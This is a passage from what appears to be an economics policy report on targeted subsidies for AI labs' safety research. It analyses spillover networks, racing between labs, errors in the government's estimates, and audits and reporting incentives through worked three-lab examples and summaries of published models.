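The public-good example of Galeotti and colleagues, which the running model follows, has a positive externality, but its planner uses yet another instrument. Residents clear snow from their neighbourhood, and a city councillor can change how much the city clears for each of them. The more the city clears, the less the residents have to do. Total welfare is −Σ x_i², so w is negative, and the planner wants residents to do less work. With a large enough budget, the city clears all the snow. The theorem's result for large budgets does not cover this case.

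Using that welfare formula for subsidies would wrongly make the corrective subsidies, which are the best policy, look much worse than no policy. With h = 0 and no policy, the squared amounts in the three-lab example add up to 53.1, which is also the total loss. Under the corrective subsidies, they add up to 66.7, although the total loss falls to 50.

The ranking of labs can reverse if the government does safety work itself instead of subsidising it. Suppose h = 1 and the government tailors its work to one lab's systems, so that no other lab can use it. A unit of this work lowers total loss by 5.6 if it goes to B but only 4.7 if it goes to A, because A then does less of the work that B and C rely on. If B and C could also use half of what the government gave A, a unit for A would lower total loss by 10.3. A government should therefore subsidise A's own research, but give work that only one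 lab can use to B or C.

The theorem also allows negative amounts of safety work, which labs cannot do. When efforts are substitutes, a large intervention can produce negative amounts for the participants whom the planner discourages. Galeotti and colleagues note that if amounts cannot fall below zero, their results hold only for budgets up to some limit.

In the three-lab example, following the most amplified push lowers total loss much less than subsidising A alone. With h = 1, the best policy that keeps to the push's proportions is a subsidy of 2.5 for A and a tax of 1.5 on each unit of B's and C's work, which lowers total loss by 3.9. The same subsidy without the taxes would lower it by 10.7. If the government doubled the subsidy and both taxes, it would gain nothing compared with no policy.

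A small tax on B's and C's safety work is worth considering only if the government cannot collect the fixed levy described earlier, which would raise the money without discouraging B and C. Without the levy, the tax could still make sense, because collecting the first unit lowers welfare by 0.50 and spending it on A raises welfare by 1.06.

The theorem is more useful when safety efforts are complements and the government can make research more productive, for instance by giving labs computing power or better tools. Central labs should then get the most help. A corrective subsidy would also tend to favour them, because each unit of their work does more to raise other labs' productivity.

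### Evidence from company research

Nobody has tested a targeted subsidy on AI safety, but economists have estimated what targeting could do for company research. König, Liu and Zenou (2019), in *R&D Networks*, model companies that compete for customers but also form research alliances, in which partners lower each other's production costs. They worked out which subsidies would maximise total welfare, then estimated the model from data on alliances and companies' annual reports. They used the estimates to compare targeted subsidies with a policy that treats all companies alike, and to rank companies by the subsidy they should receive.

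A similar ranking of AI labs would have to treat lost sales differently. When a lab wins customers from its rivals by being safer, the rivals lose sales, but the public may be better protected. König and colleagues' model has no equivalent of that benefit.

In *Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation*, Trinh and Montoya-Blandón (2026) separate a company's own response to a tax incentive from the responses of the companies linked to it. They studied 1,150 American companies and linked any two that had made at least one patent deal with each other between 1980 and 2014, which gave 5,576 links. They estimated how a company's research spending, as a share of its sales, depends on the spending of the companies linked to it and on the price of research after federal tax incentives.

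The companies fall into two types:

| | Self-driven | Peer-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Share of companies | 66% | 34% |
| Rise in research intensity when the company's own tax price falls by 1% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Rise when its partners' average research intensity goes up by 10% | 1.3% | 2.2% |

The figures leave out later rounds of partners responding to each other. To include them, Trinh and Montoya-Blandón simulated a 1% cut in the tax price. A company's research intensity rose by 2% to 10% when it received the cut. When all the other companies received it instead, the typical rise was 1.0% to 1.3%.

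The companies that gained most from others' tax cuts were rarely the ones whose own tax cuts helped others most. Most of the strongest receivers were peer-driven, while most of the strongest senders were self-driven and held central positions. Of the top 20 senders, 13 were in computing and communications. A government that chose companies because they learn a lot from others would therefore miss many of those that spread research furthest.

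Trinh and Montoya-Blandón recommend spending a limited budget on the companies where a tax cut most increases research across the whole network, including the company's own research. General Electric, Apple and Procter & Gamble rank highly on this measure, as do some much smaller, well-connected companies.

But the ranking does not show where a unit of money achieves most. A 1% tax cut costs the government far more at Apple than at a small company, and a 1% rise in research intensity also means far more research at Apple. The study helps to estimate r_i and how other companies react, which are both in the formula at the start of this section. A government would still have to divide by the cost of the tax cut and decide how much the extra research is worth.

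Trinh and Montoya-Blandón also based their estimates on differences between companies, not on following each company before and after a tax change. Companies that form many links tend to spend more on research anyway. When they allowed for this in a version with a single type of company, the estimated effect of partners fell from 0.190 to 0.157.

Both partner effects in the table are positive, so research investments in this network are complements. Like the evidence from cancer research, this result may not carry over to AI safety, because both companies have to agree to a patent deal. If labs instead cut back when others spend more, the strongest senders may still be the best targets, but a government could not count on subsidising them to raise other labs' spending.

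The 2026 paper *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* adds another reason for caution about ranking companies. It sets a research subsidy for each company by comparing society's return on the company's research with the company's own return. These returns differ partly because of knowledge spillovers, which favour a subsidy, and partly because an innovation shifts production between companies, which can favour either a subsidy or a tax. The best subsidy rate also tends to be higher for innovators whose customers are companies with high profit margins, which could matter for a lab that sells its models to other businesses. Rates based on today's returns are correct only if the ratios between private and social returns stay the same after the policy, as with the labs' shortfalls in the running model.

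### Paying for links or for effort

The government could also use a limited budget to pay labs to share more. In the three-lab example with h = 1 and no other policy, raising the share of A's work that B and C can use from 50% to 51% lowers total loss by 0.56. Spending 0.53 on A's subsidy would lower it by about the same amount. So the government should start by paying A to share if A would accept less than 0.53 for each extra percentage point, and by subsidising A's safety work if A wants more.

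This comparison treats links as something the government can buy directly. In *Network Interventions*, participants choose their own links, and their efforts are complements. A subsidy for a link then has the same effect on welfare as a certain mixture of subsidies for the two participants' effort, and the government only has to compare the costs. The link subsidy costs more than the mixture by

2(q + t) / f

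where q is what the link is worth to each participant apart from its effect on effort, t is the total subsidy already paid per unit of that link, and f measures how steeply the cost of forming links rises.

The earlier rule that the government should pay for links only if participants would rather avoid them therefore follows from the sign of q. If q is negative, the first bit of link subsidy is cheaper than the mixture, so if the government subsidises the effort of two connected participants, it should also subsidise their link. A lab would have a negative q if it expected to lose customers whenever it worked closely with a rival.

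The cost of forming links, f, affects how much cheaper one subsidy is than the other, but not which one is cheaper. The result also holds whatever weights the planner gives to different participants' effort. Even in a simulation where the planner cared only about the strength of links, the best policy included subsidies for effort. With other cost functions, the case for paying only for effort still holds if the cost of links rises steeply enough and the benefits of effort to others do not grow too fast.

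The advice reverses if participants choose links without thinking about effort. For example, students may choose friends for social reasons, even though friendships also affect how much they study. In that case, more effort doesn't strengthen links, so the planner has to pay for links separately. If spillovers are strong enough, the planner should pay only for links.

Labs could fit either case. A lab that plans a joint project on testing models probably considers how much work its partner will do. A lab that publishes a paper to attract recruits may not care how much safety work its readers do, so paying it more for research might not make it share a larger part of its results. Before applying either rule, a government would also need evidence that the labs' efforts are complements.

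*Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks* (Kor, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models a planner who uses one budget to change both links and returns directly. When initial returns are negligible, the best change in a link is proportional to the product of the two participants' centralities, unless the link reaches its upper or lower limit. Under complements, the planner strengthens links, especially between central participants, and if the budget is large enough, every pair of participants ends up with the strongest possible link.

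When one lab's safety spending substitutes for another's, the planner strengthens links between two groups of labs and weakens links within each group. With a large budget, the groups are as close to equal in size as possible, with every link between them at full strength and no links within them. Finding the best division is computationally hard in large networks, but with nine labs a computer would need to check only 126 divisions.

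For AI labs, this would mean stopping some of them from using each other's safety research, which makes little sense in the running model. Kor and colleagues use the same investment game as Galeotti and colleagues, in which a link between two participants does harm if their investments are substitutes and both invest. Links between the two groups become valuable because one group ends up investing negative amounts. Safety spending cannot be negative. In the running model, a lab is never worse off for gaining access to more of another lab's work, although it may then cut its own spending, which could hurt labs that rely on its work.

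Changing links can also affect who gains. Kor and colleagues find that changing both links and returns raises total welfare more than changing returns alone, but can increase inequality when the budget is moderate. In the three-lab example, more sharing by A helps B and C without changing A's own loss, so paying A enough to outweigh its reasons for holding back makes all three better off.

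## Does the answer survive when labs are racing?

The corrective subsidies are calculated as if labs chose only how much safety work to do. Labs also choose how fast to build more capable systems, and a lab that releases a strong model early can win customers, investors and staff from the others. A safety subsidy may also speed up development, because a lab that becomes safer may decide it can go faster.

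### Adding speed to the three-lab example

Suppose each lab also chooses an amount of extra speed, z_i. For each unit of speed, its systems need one more unit of safety, so its shortfall becomes

d_i = T + z_i − X_i

Speed costs the lab ½ z_i². Each unit also wins it business worth 8, all of which its rivals lose, so the three labs together gain nothing from going faster. Each lab speeds up until

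z_i = 8 − d_i

A lab with a smaller shortfall therefore goes faster, because extra speed does it less damage.

With T = 10 and no policy, A does 6 units of safety work and chooses 2 units of speed. B and C each do 5 units of safety work and choose 3 units of speed. They go faster than A because they can use half of its work. If B received one more unit of help from A, it would cut its own work by a third of a unit, increase its speed by a third of a unit and end up a third of a unit safer. Without the race, it would end up half a unit safer.

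If the government can also tax speed, the subsidy formula still holds. With h = 1, a tax of 6 on each unit of speed is just enough to stop the race, and the labs are then back in the original example.

Without a tax on speed, the best rates are different:

| Public harm (h) | A, no race | A, with a race | B and C (each), no race | B and C (each), with a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | subsidy of 3.3 | tax of 1.5 | none | tax of 4 |
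| 1 | subsidy of 6 | subsidy of 2.4 | subsidy of 2 | tax of 1.4 |
| 4 | subsidy of 8.2 | subsidy of 8.3 | subsidy of 3.6 | subsidy of 2.5 |

The taxes in the table work by making labs less safe, so that they slow down. No sensible government would try this. The taxes arise when the public has little at stake, because the race then wastes more than the extra safety work is worth. With h = 4, preventing public harm matters so much that A's subsidy hardly changes. A still gets better terms than B and C in every row, so favouring the lab whose work others use is still right.

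Subsidies alone achieve little, though. With h = 1, total loss is 140 without any policy and 136 with the best subsidies. Stopping the race would reduce it to 80 without subsidies and to 60 with the correct ones. A government that ignored the race and paid subsidies of 6, 2 and 2 would raise total loss to 152.

These numbers depend on how much business speed wins. If each unit of speed won only 2 instead of 8, the labs would choose no extra speed, and with h = 1 the original subsidies would be correct.

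### Do safer labs go faster?

Gan estimates how much of a safety gain labs would lose by speeding up. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research, and each spends a fixed 5% on safety. Gan sets the model up so that racing labs put 50% into capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But they raise their research share to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Gan also tries larger improvements, up to a doubling of productivity, and finds that the labs' response offsets between 26% and 34% of the gain.

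Gan also models a rule that makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety. The labs put the other 75% into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. If a common rule also set the pace that was best for the labs as a group, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

On these figures, a policy that made safety research more productive would keep at least about two thirds of its benefit. A subsidy might do better or worse, because labs in Gan's model do not choose how much safety work to do. They also earn nothing from customers, which makes it easier for them to move computing power into research. The 75% chance of catastrophe is a scenario Gan takes from a forecasting group, not an estimate from data.

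A government that wants to slow the race cannot rely on slowing one well-chosen lab. If a single lab in Gan's model adopts the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. Risk falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as if every lab had to follow that pace. A subsidy for A's safety work can help B and C even if they do nothing in return, but most of the benefit of slowing down depends on the other labs doing the same.

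Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that better safety research can also slow a race. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger until the more capable firm passes the threshold. After that, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

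The firms may race at full speed, or they may pace themselves by advancing together at speed g. Which of these can last depends on three numbers. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and λ is the rate at which disasters strike above the threshold. If λ is constant, the results are:

| Danger (λ) | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
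| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.9. If safety research is slow, with g = 0.05, the limits are 0.95 and 1.9, so the firms race. With g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so either outcome can last. With g = 0.6, the upper limit falls to 0.8, so only pacing can last.

Faster safety research has two opposing effects here. It makes racing less dangerous, as in Gan's model, but it also lets firms that stay at the threshold grow faster, so they give up less by not racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as large as the first, provided that each further step beyond the threshold adds no more danger than the step before. But safety research cannot always end a race, because if danger starts at zero and rises slowly enough beyond the threshold, racing can last however close g comes to 1.

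The two models differ mainly in what firms can do. Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see each other's progress and settle on a safe pace. If real labs can do the same, the case for subsidising A becomes stronger, because moving a shared threshold takes work that every lab can use.

Pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress. With g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, as above, pacing fails if new models stay secret for longer than about 0.6 units of time. In that time, a firm that secretly raced would gain a lead of 0.3 over a rival that kept to the agreed speed. Tests that reveal how capable a lab's unreleased models are could therefore have a value that the subsidy formula leaves out.

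### When everyone shares capability research

The earlier calculation treated capability leaks as a harm, but Gan finds that complete sharing would help. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead by moving faster. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's systems, so that lab would bear all the extra danger its research created. Labs would then slow to the pace that was best for them as a group.

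This is unlikely to turn an ordinary leak into a benefit. A lab that uses a method for months before publishing it still gets a head start. Labs would also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read what they published. The partial, one-way links in the three-lab example are also far from the complete sharing Gan describes.

### Money that a lab can spend on speed

The corrective subsidy pays only for safety work. But a lab can run safety and capability experiments on the same chips, so cheaper computing power helps with both. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies what happens when a government or supplier changes the price of computing power.

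Each lab in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B X_p^β

s = A X_s^α p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power that the lab uses for performance and for safety. A and B are how productive the lab is at safety and at performance, and α and β are how quickly each improves with more computing power. These letters are unrelated to the labs in the running example and the rates in the previous model. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance improves. A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of the labs' total performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster are s, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

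If the labs are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β, and less likely when it is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1. A lab that doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance raises its performance by 41%. With θ = 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%. With θ = 0.5, they rise by 19%. Safety research that kept more capable systems easy to control would lower θ, so it could turn a harmful subsidy for computing power into a useful one.

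A small subsidy for one lab can do harm, because the lab buys more computing power and uses much of it to compete. A very large subsidy can do good, because rivals then have almost no chance of winning and the lab can spend on safety without falling behind. Jensen and colleagues find that the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100% as the price the lab pays approaches zero. They warn that this assumes a prize of fixed size. A lab that also wanted a more capable system for its own sake would keep spending on performance even when its rivals had almost no chance of winning.

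In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe if the market is below a critical size, but more likely to cause one if the market is above it.

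The critical size is also where firms stop expecting to gain from building AGI. Above it, they expect AGI to leave them worse off but keep racing. In a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Below the critical size, a firm that succeeds has something to lose, which may be why it spends more of any extra money on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

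A subsidy for each unit of safety work is better than extra resources because it makes safety cheaper relative to speed. But a lab may use the subsidy to pay for safety work it would have done anyway and spend the money it saves on capability research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result suggests that this would raise the risk in a crowded market. Paying only for work beyond what a lab would otherwise do, which earlier looked like a way to save public money, would also leave the lab less to spend on speed.

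### Should the government help the leader or the laggard?

The three labs that publish almost all safety research on extreme risks also build some of the most capable systems. Subsidies for labs whose research has large spillovers would therefore go mostly to leaders in the race, and could widen their lead.

Jensen and colleagues compare helping a leader with helping a laggard. In their example, the leader gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same computing power, and the government halves the price for one of them. If either lab could cause a disaster, the answer depends on θ:

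| Difficulty of making capable systems safe (θ) | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Low | Usually the laggard |
| Fairly high | The leader |
| Very high | Neither |

When θ is low, both labs are willing to spend on safety, but a laggard that falls further behind cuts corners to keep up. When θ is high, two evenly matched labs both cut corners, so it is better to give the leader a large enough advantage to slow down. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better than helping the laggard unless better performance makes safety much easier to achieve.

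Jensen and colleagues find that helping the more careful lab reliably improves safety only if that lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only if the danger comes from the winner. If a lab is careful because it would lose more in a disaster, helping its less careful rival can be better, because the careful lab will not cut many corners even when it is losing, and the rival may become safer under less pressure. Jensen and colleagues checked all these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them.

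*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind. The 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players shared it.

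A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a player who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether people behaved more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and whether people who generally liked risk chose unsafe development more often. They found neither effect. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions and found that people copied their opponents. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen safe development, the participant's odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

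Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. But this estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For participants who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimate was that a larger lead raised the odds of another unsafe choice.

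So the evidence on laggards is weak. The evidence for copying is stronger, and copying would make safety efforts complements. But we can infer little from it about how companies would respond to a subsidy, because the participants risked only their own winnings, could not share research, and did not answer to a board or a regulator.

### Learning from a rival's launch

Labs also learn about safety by watching what happens when a rival releases a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a new AI system now or test it privately and release it later. If one firm releases early, everyone learns whether its system is safe. Because the two systems resemble each other, the rival also learns something about its own.

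Knowing how a rival's release turned out can be worth a lot to a firm. Suppose each system has a 30% chance of being unsafe, private tests catch half of all unsafe systems, and the two firms' risks have a correlation of 0.8. If a firm's test finds nothing wrong, its system still has an 18% chance of being unsafe. That chance falls to 3% if the rival has released a system that turned out to be safe, and rises to 75% if the rival's system did harm.

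When tests are imprecise, each firm may free-ride by waiting for the other to release first, even though their combined earnings would be higher if both released early. But a firm that releases first also keeps a larger share of the market, and when tests are fairly precise, this can lead both firms to release too early. Similarity between their systems strengthens the incentive to release early, because it makes it more likely that both systems are safe and will compete. Labs that learn the most from each other's launches may therefore also have strong reasons to rush.

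The subsidy formula would pay a lab for any information that helps its rivals, including what they learn from its launch. That would be a mistake if the launch exposed the public to an unsafe system. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would do great harm to society, neither firm should usually release early. The firms' free-riding then protects the public. A government should instead pay labs to share their pre-launch test results, which labs keep private in this model.

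The model also gives a reason for caution about charging labs for all the harm they cause. Choi and colleagues first consider a single firm and compare its decision to release a system with what would be best for society. The firm ignores part of the harm, but it also ignores the benefits to consumers that it cannot charge for. To balance the two, its liability should be

L = D / (1 + C)

where D is the harm to society and C is the consumers' benefit for each unit of the firm's profit. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm, it should pay for a third of the harm. With two firms, correct liability would not stop a race, so the government would also have to reduce the advantage of going first or regulate releases directly.

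### Competing for customers

A race need not work against safety if customers punish accidents. In Tsoy's supply-chain model, the firms that build products on a supplier's language model pay for accidents, so safety training lowers their costs and helps them win sales. Each firm gains more from a safety improvement it keeps to itself than from one its competitors share. When two firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), a shared improvement raises a firm's sales 60% as much as a private one.

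Tsoy's supplier may invest too little partly because, when every firm shares an improvement, competition passes much of its value on to customers. If a lab in A's position competed with B and C for customers, it would have one reason to do safety work and another to keep the results secret. This strengthens the case for paying for publication as well as research.

Tsoy also allows for spillovers that weaken as the supplier does more. A firm's own data suit its product better, so n examples from the supplier are worth roughly n^ρ of the firm's own, where ρ is typically below 1. With ρ = 0.5, the first 10,000 examples are worth about 100 of the firm's own, and the next 10,000 add about 41. In the three-lab example, by contrast, B and C can use half of A's work no matter how much A does. If real spillovers weaken as Tsoy assumes, a government that measured them at today's level of work would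 pay too much for a large increase.

In this model, legal minimums for safety raise investment whether they apply to the supplier or to the firms. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues found, and attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. But strict minimums, unlike a subsidy, lower profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the supplier out of the market.

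### Races on unequal networks

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, model a race on a network in which some developers have many more links than others. The links determine which developers compete with each other and whom each can imitate, but they do not carry safety knowledge.

Each of about 1,000 simulated developers is either always safe or always unsafe. It races against each of its neighbours and sometimes copies one that is doing better. Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast but lose everything in a disaster with probability p. If winning the race is the main reward, two developers do better if both are safe when p is above 33%. But an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize, so when everyone competes with everyone else, unsafe behaviour tends to spread if p is below about 78%. When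 p is between these two figures, the developers need regulation to reach the outcome that is best for them.

Unsafe behaviour is much less common when a few developers, called hubs, have many links and most have few. In short races, hubs tend to be safe, and others copy them. Forcing the best-connected developers to be safe makes the rest safer still. In long races, where developers earn most of their money along the way, the largest hub is usually enough to convert all the others if its commitment to safety is unbreakable. This happens even when the danger is so low that everyone would be better off going faster.

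This supports giving special attention to well-connected labs, but it only weakly supports a subsidy. Hubs are influential in the simulation because their combined earnings from many races make them look successful. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the advantage of unequal networks almost disappeared. They also found that when too few developers had a fixed commitment to safety, giving those developers extra money did not make up for the shortage. The real industry has fewer than ten leading labs, so it has no hub linked to many small developers that have few other neighbours to copy.

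### What each result depends on

None of these models combines a race with a spillover matrix like G:

| Model | Who can use whose safety knowledge | Case for subsidising a lab like A | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | No links between labs' safety work | Weaker | Labs go faster when safety research improves |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms benefit equally from outside research | Stronger | Firms have a safe pace and can see each other's progress |
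| Jensen and colleagues | No links | Reversed for some small subsidies | Labs can spend the subsidy on performance |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No links in the main results | Reversed in a crowded market | Labs receive general resources |
| Choi and colleagues | Each firm learns from the other's launch | Reversed for knowledge that comes from early launches | An unsafe launch does great public harm |
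| Tsoy | All firms use the supplier's work | Stronger | Firms pay for accidents, and nobody races for capability |
| Cimpeanu and colleagues | No links; developers copy behaviour | Stronger for hubs | Hubs earn more because they have more links |

The answer reverses most clearly in models where labs can spend a subsidy on something other than safety research, such as extra computing power or an early launch. A government could avoid much of this problem by paying for specific work, such as a published test, and by not paying labs for work they would have done anyway.

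A lab may also speed up because it has become safer, and this would be harder to prevent, since even a subsidy spent exactly as intended could cause it. Researchers could check whether labs that adopt a rival's safety method then shorten their testing or release models sooner. If they do, the government would need some limit or charge on every lab's speed. Without one, it should rely less on safety subsidies, except where the public has so much at stake that the extra safety is worth a faster race.

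## What if the government cannot see the links or the spending?

The subsidy calculations so far assume that a government knows which labs learn from which, can measure each lab's safety work and can make every lab take part. In practice, a government would have only rough evidence of the links and little evidence of spending beyond what the labs report, and some labs might not want to take part.

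### What a mistake costs

Suppose h = 0 and the government mistakes B for the lab whose work the others use. It pays B the 3.33 per unit that A should get. B then does 5.4 units of work instead of 3.75, and no other lab can use any of it. Total loss rises from 53.1 with no policy to 55.9. A subsidy of 1.2 for every lab lowers total loss only to 52, but the government can pay it without knowing any of the links.

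If the government knows that exactly one lab helps the other two but is unsure which, the targeted subsidy beats the single rate on average only when the government has at least a 66% chance of picking the right lab.

Mistakes about the strength of a link matter much less. Suppose the government pays A 3.33 because it believes that B and C can use half of A's work, but the true share is different:

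| Share of A's work that B and C can really use | A's correct subsidy | Share of the possible gain from paying 3.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.12 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 3.66 | 99% |
| 1 | 3.33 | 100% |

A's correct subsidy hardly changes once the share is above one half, because stronger links make each unit of A's work more useful but also leave B and C with smaller shortfalls. Paying A 3.33 does harm only if the true share is below about 0.19.

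Picking the wrong lab is also less serious when the public has more at stake. With h = 1, a government that swapped A's and B's subsidies would still lower total loss from 79.7 to 71.8, because B's extra work protects the public from B's own systems. But that is only 40% of the possible gain, compared with 80% from the best single rate.

A government should therefore find out which labs produce work that others use before it tries to measure exact shares. Existing counts of published papers are good enough to start with.

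### Planning for the worst case

A government could plan for errors in its estimates. *Robust Intervention in Networks* (Jeong, Lim and Shin, 2025) studies a planner who divides resources among participants to bring each one's outcome close to a target. The planner knows the average strength of each link and how much it might vary, but not whether errors in different links tend to occur together. The planner chooses the plan that does best when the errors combine in the most harmful way.

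The opponent always makes the errors reinforce each other. Suppose the government expects lab C to be able to use 0.5 of each unit of A's work, give or take 0.2, and 0.4 of each unit of B's, give or take 0.05. If it buys 10 units from each, it expects C to gain 9 units. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel and the typical error would be about 2.1. The opponent makes them add up in full, so the typical error is 2.5. Spreading money over several labs may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

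Jeong and colleagues find that when the planner is uncertain enough about an influential participant, it should move resources to one with less influence but more predictable links. For AI labs, this might mean favouring a lab that publishes a moderate amount of research over one that probably shares more, but only through informal contacts. The basic version of the model omits crowding out, because participants do not react to the policy.

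### Asking the labs

Labs know more than the government about whose work they use, but they may have reason to lie. In the earlier scheme with h = 0, B and C each pay a levy of 2.78 to fund A's subsidy. If B reports honestly, its loss including the levy is 13.9. If B falsely claims that it uses none of A's work, the government drops B's levy and cuts A's subsidy. B can still use what A publishes, and its loss falls to 12.5.

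Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (*Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, 2026) propose a way to set subsidies without mapping the network or relying on participants' goodwill. Their planner pays everyone the same price for a given activity, but the price can vary between activities. For AI labs, the planner might pay one price for interpretability research and another for tests of dangerous capabilities.

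The planner sets trial prices and picks a participant at random. It moves to someone who influences that participant, then to someone who influences them, and so on, stopping after a random number of steps. It makes two such walks from the same starting point, counting the incoming links of the participants it passes. The participants at the start and at the end of each walk then report how they would respond to the prices, given their own costs. The planner combines the answers, adjusts the prices slightly and starts again with another participant. A single adjustment can be far off, but the adjustments are right on average, so the prices approach the ones that maximise total welfare.

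Because everyone faces the same price, the method gives most weight to participants who are strongly influenced by others. But a corrective subsidy set separately for each lab depends on that lab's spillovers to others, so this method would not give the right amount.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a network of 317,080 researchers linked by joint papers, with a simulated agency funding ten fields. Other distributed methods needed at least 316 times as many exchanges between participants as theirs to come within 0.001% of the possible gain. Needing fewer exchanges would help little with nine labs, since a government could question all of them.

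The method's treatment of lying is more relevant. In the model, a participant with higher costs gains less directly from a subsidy but absorbs more from its neighbours, so whether it would gain by overstating or understating its costs depends on the network. The planner therefore shows the participant several summaries of the walks and tells it only that one is genuine. The fakes include one under which overstating would backfire and one under which understating would.

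This works on ambiguity-averse participants, who judge each possible answer by the worst case they cannot rule out. Any substantial lie might backfire, so they report almost truthfully. An optimist who assumes the best case still exaggerates in one direction, and someone who averages the summaries into a single guess exaggerates in the other. Even an ambiguity-averse participant may lie if the planner accepts too wide a range of answers.

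AI labs probably would not behave this way. Psychologists and economists have documented ambiguity aversion in people, but a lab can hire analysts to work out which summary is genuine, and it already knows a good deal about its few rivals. Zhang and colleagues also assume that efforts are strategic complements. They suggest payments that make honesty profitable for participants who simply maximise their expected payoff, and audits for malicious ones.

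### When honest reports cost money

Audits can change the best policy as well as reveal whether labs are telling the truth. Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, models two groups of producers that specialise in opposite directions. The government can see their average activity, but the average is the same whichever group specialises in which direction. Similarly, total safety work in the three-lab example doesn't show which lab's work the others use. With no policy, the total is 12.5 units, and it would still be 12.5 if that lab were B.

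Specialisation in Jaag's model exposes households to risks they cannot insure against, so the government charges producers for differences between their activities. It also needs to know which group has gone which way, so that it can direct a public service to the right one. It can buy imperfect data, pay a fixed price for a certified record, or ask a spokesperson for one group and audit the answer at random. To keep the spokesperson honest, the chance of an audit has to be at least

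(G + δ) / (F + G)

Here G is what the spokesperson would gain from a successful lie, F is the fine for lying, and δ is a safety margin. With F = 10 and δ = 0.5, the government has to audit 21% of reports if G = 2, and 32% if G = 4.

The gain from lying grows with the difference between the groups, so each increase in specialisation makes the government spend more on audits. Jaag proves that the best charge on specialisation is therefore higher when the government relies on audits than when it buys a certificate, although both reveal the same information. More expensive audits can raise the charge further but never lower it. The proof covers producers who do not change their activity in anticipation of better-targeted services.

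Similar reasoning applies to a safety subsidy, although Jaag's charge does not fall on safety work. A higher subsidy rate makes a false claim more profitable, so the government has to audit more. Suppose h = 0 and each increase of 1 in A's subsidy requires audits that cost 0.3. A's best subsidy then falls from 3.33 to 2.8. Audit costs raise the best charge and lower the best subsidy because both changes reduce what a liar can gain.

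A government could try to save on audits by asking A and B separately how much of A's work B uses, and paying both when their answers match. Jaag finds that honesty can be an equilibrium under this scheme, but so can both giving the same uninformative answer every time. Random audits avoid this problem only if the government commits to them in advance, because once it expects everyone to be honest, it will see each audit as a waste of money.

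### When labs misjudge each other

Even a government that knew the network perfectly could get unexpected results if the labs had different models of it. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) studies players who each plan with their own model of the network. It compares how well a player expects to do with how well it does once everyone has acted. Even tiny disagreements about the links can make this gap arbitrarily large, and standard measures of centrality do not reliably identify whose misjudgements matter most.

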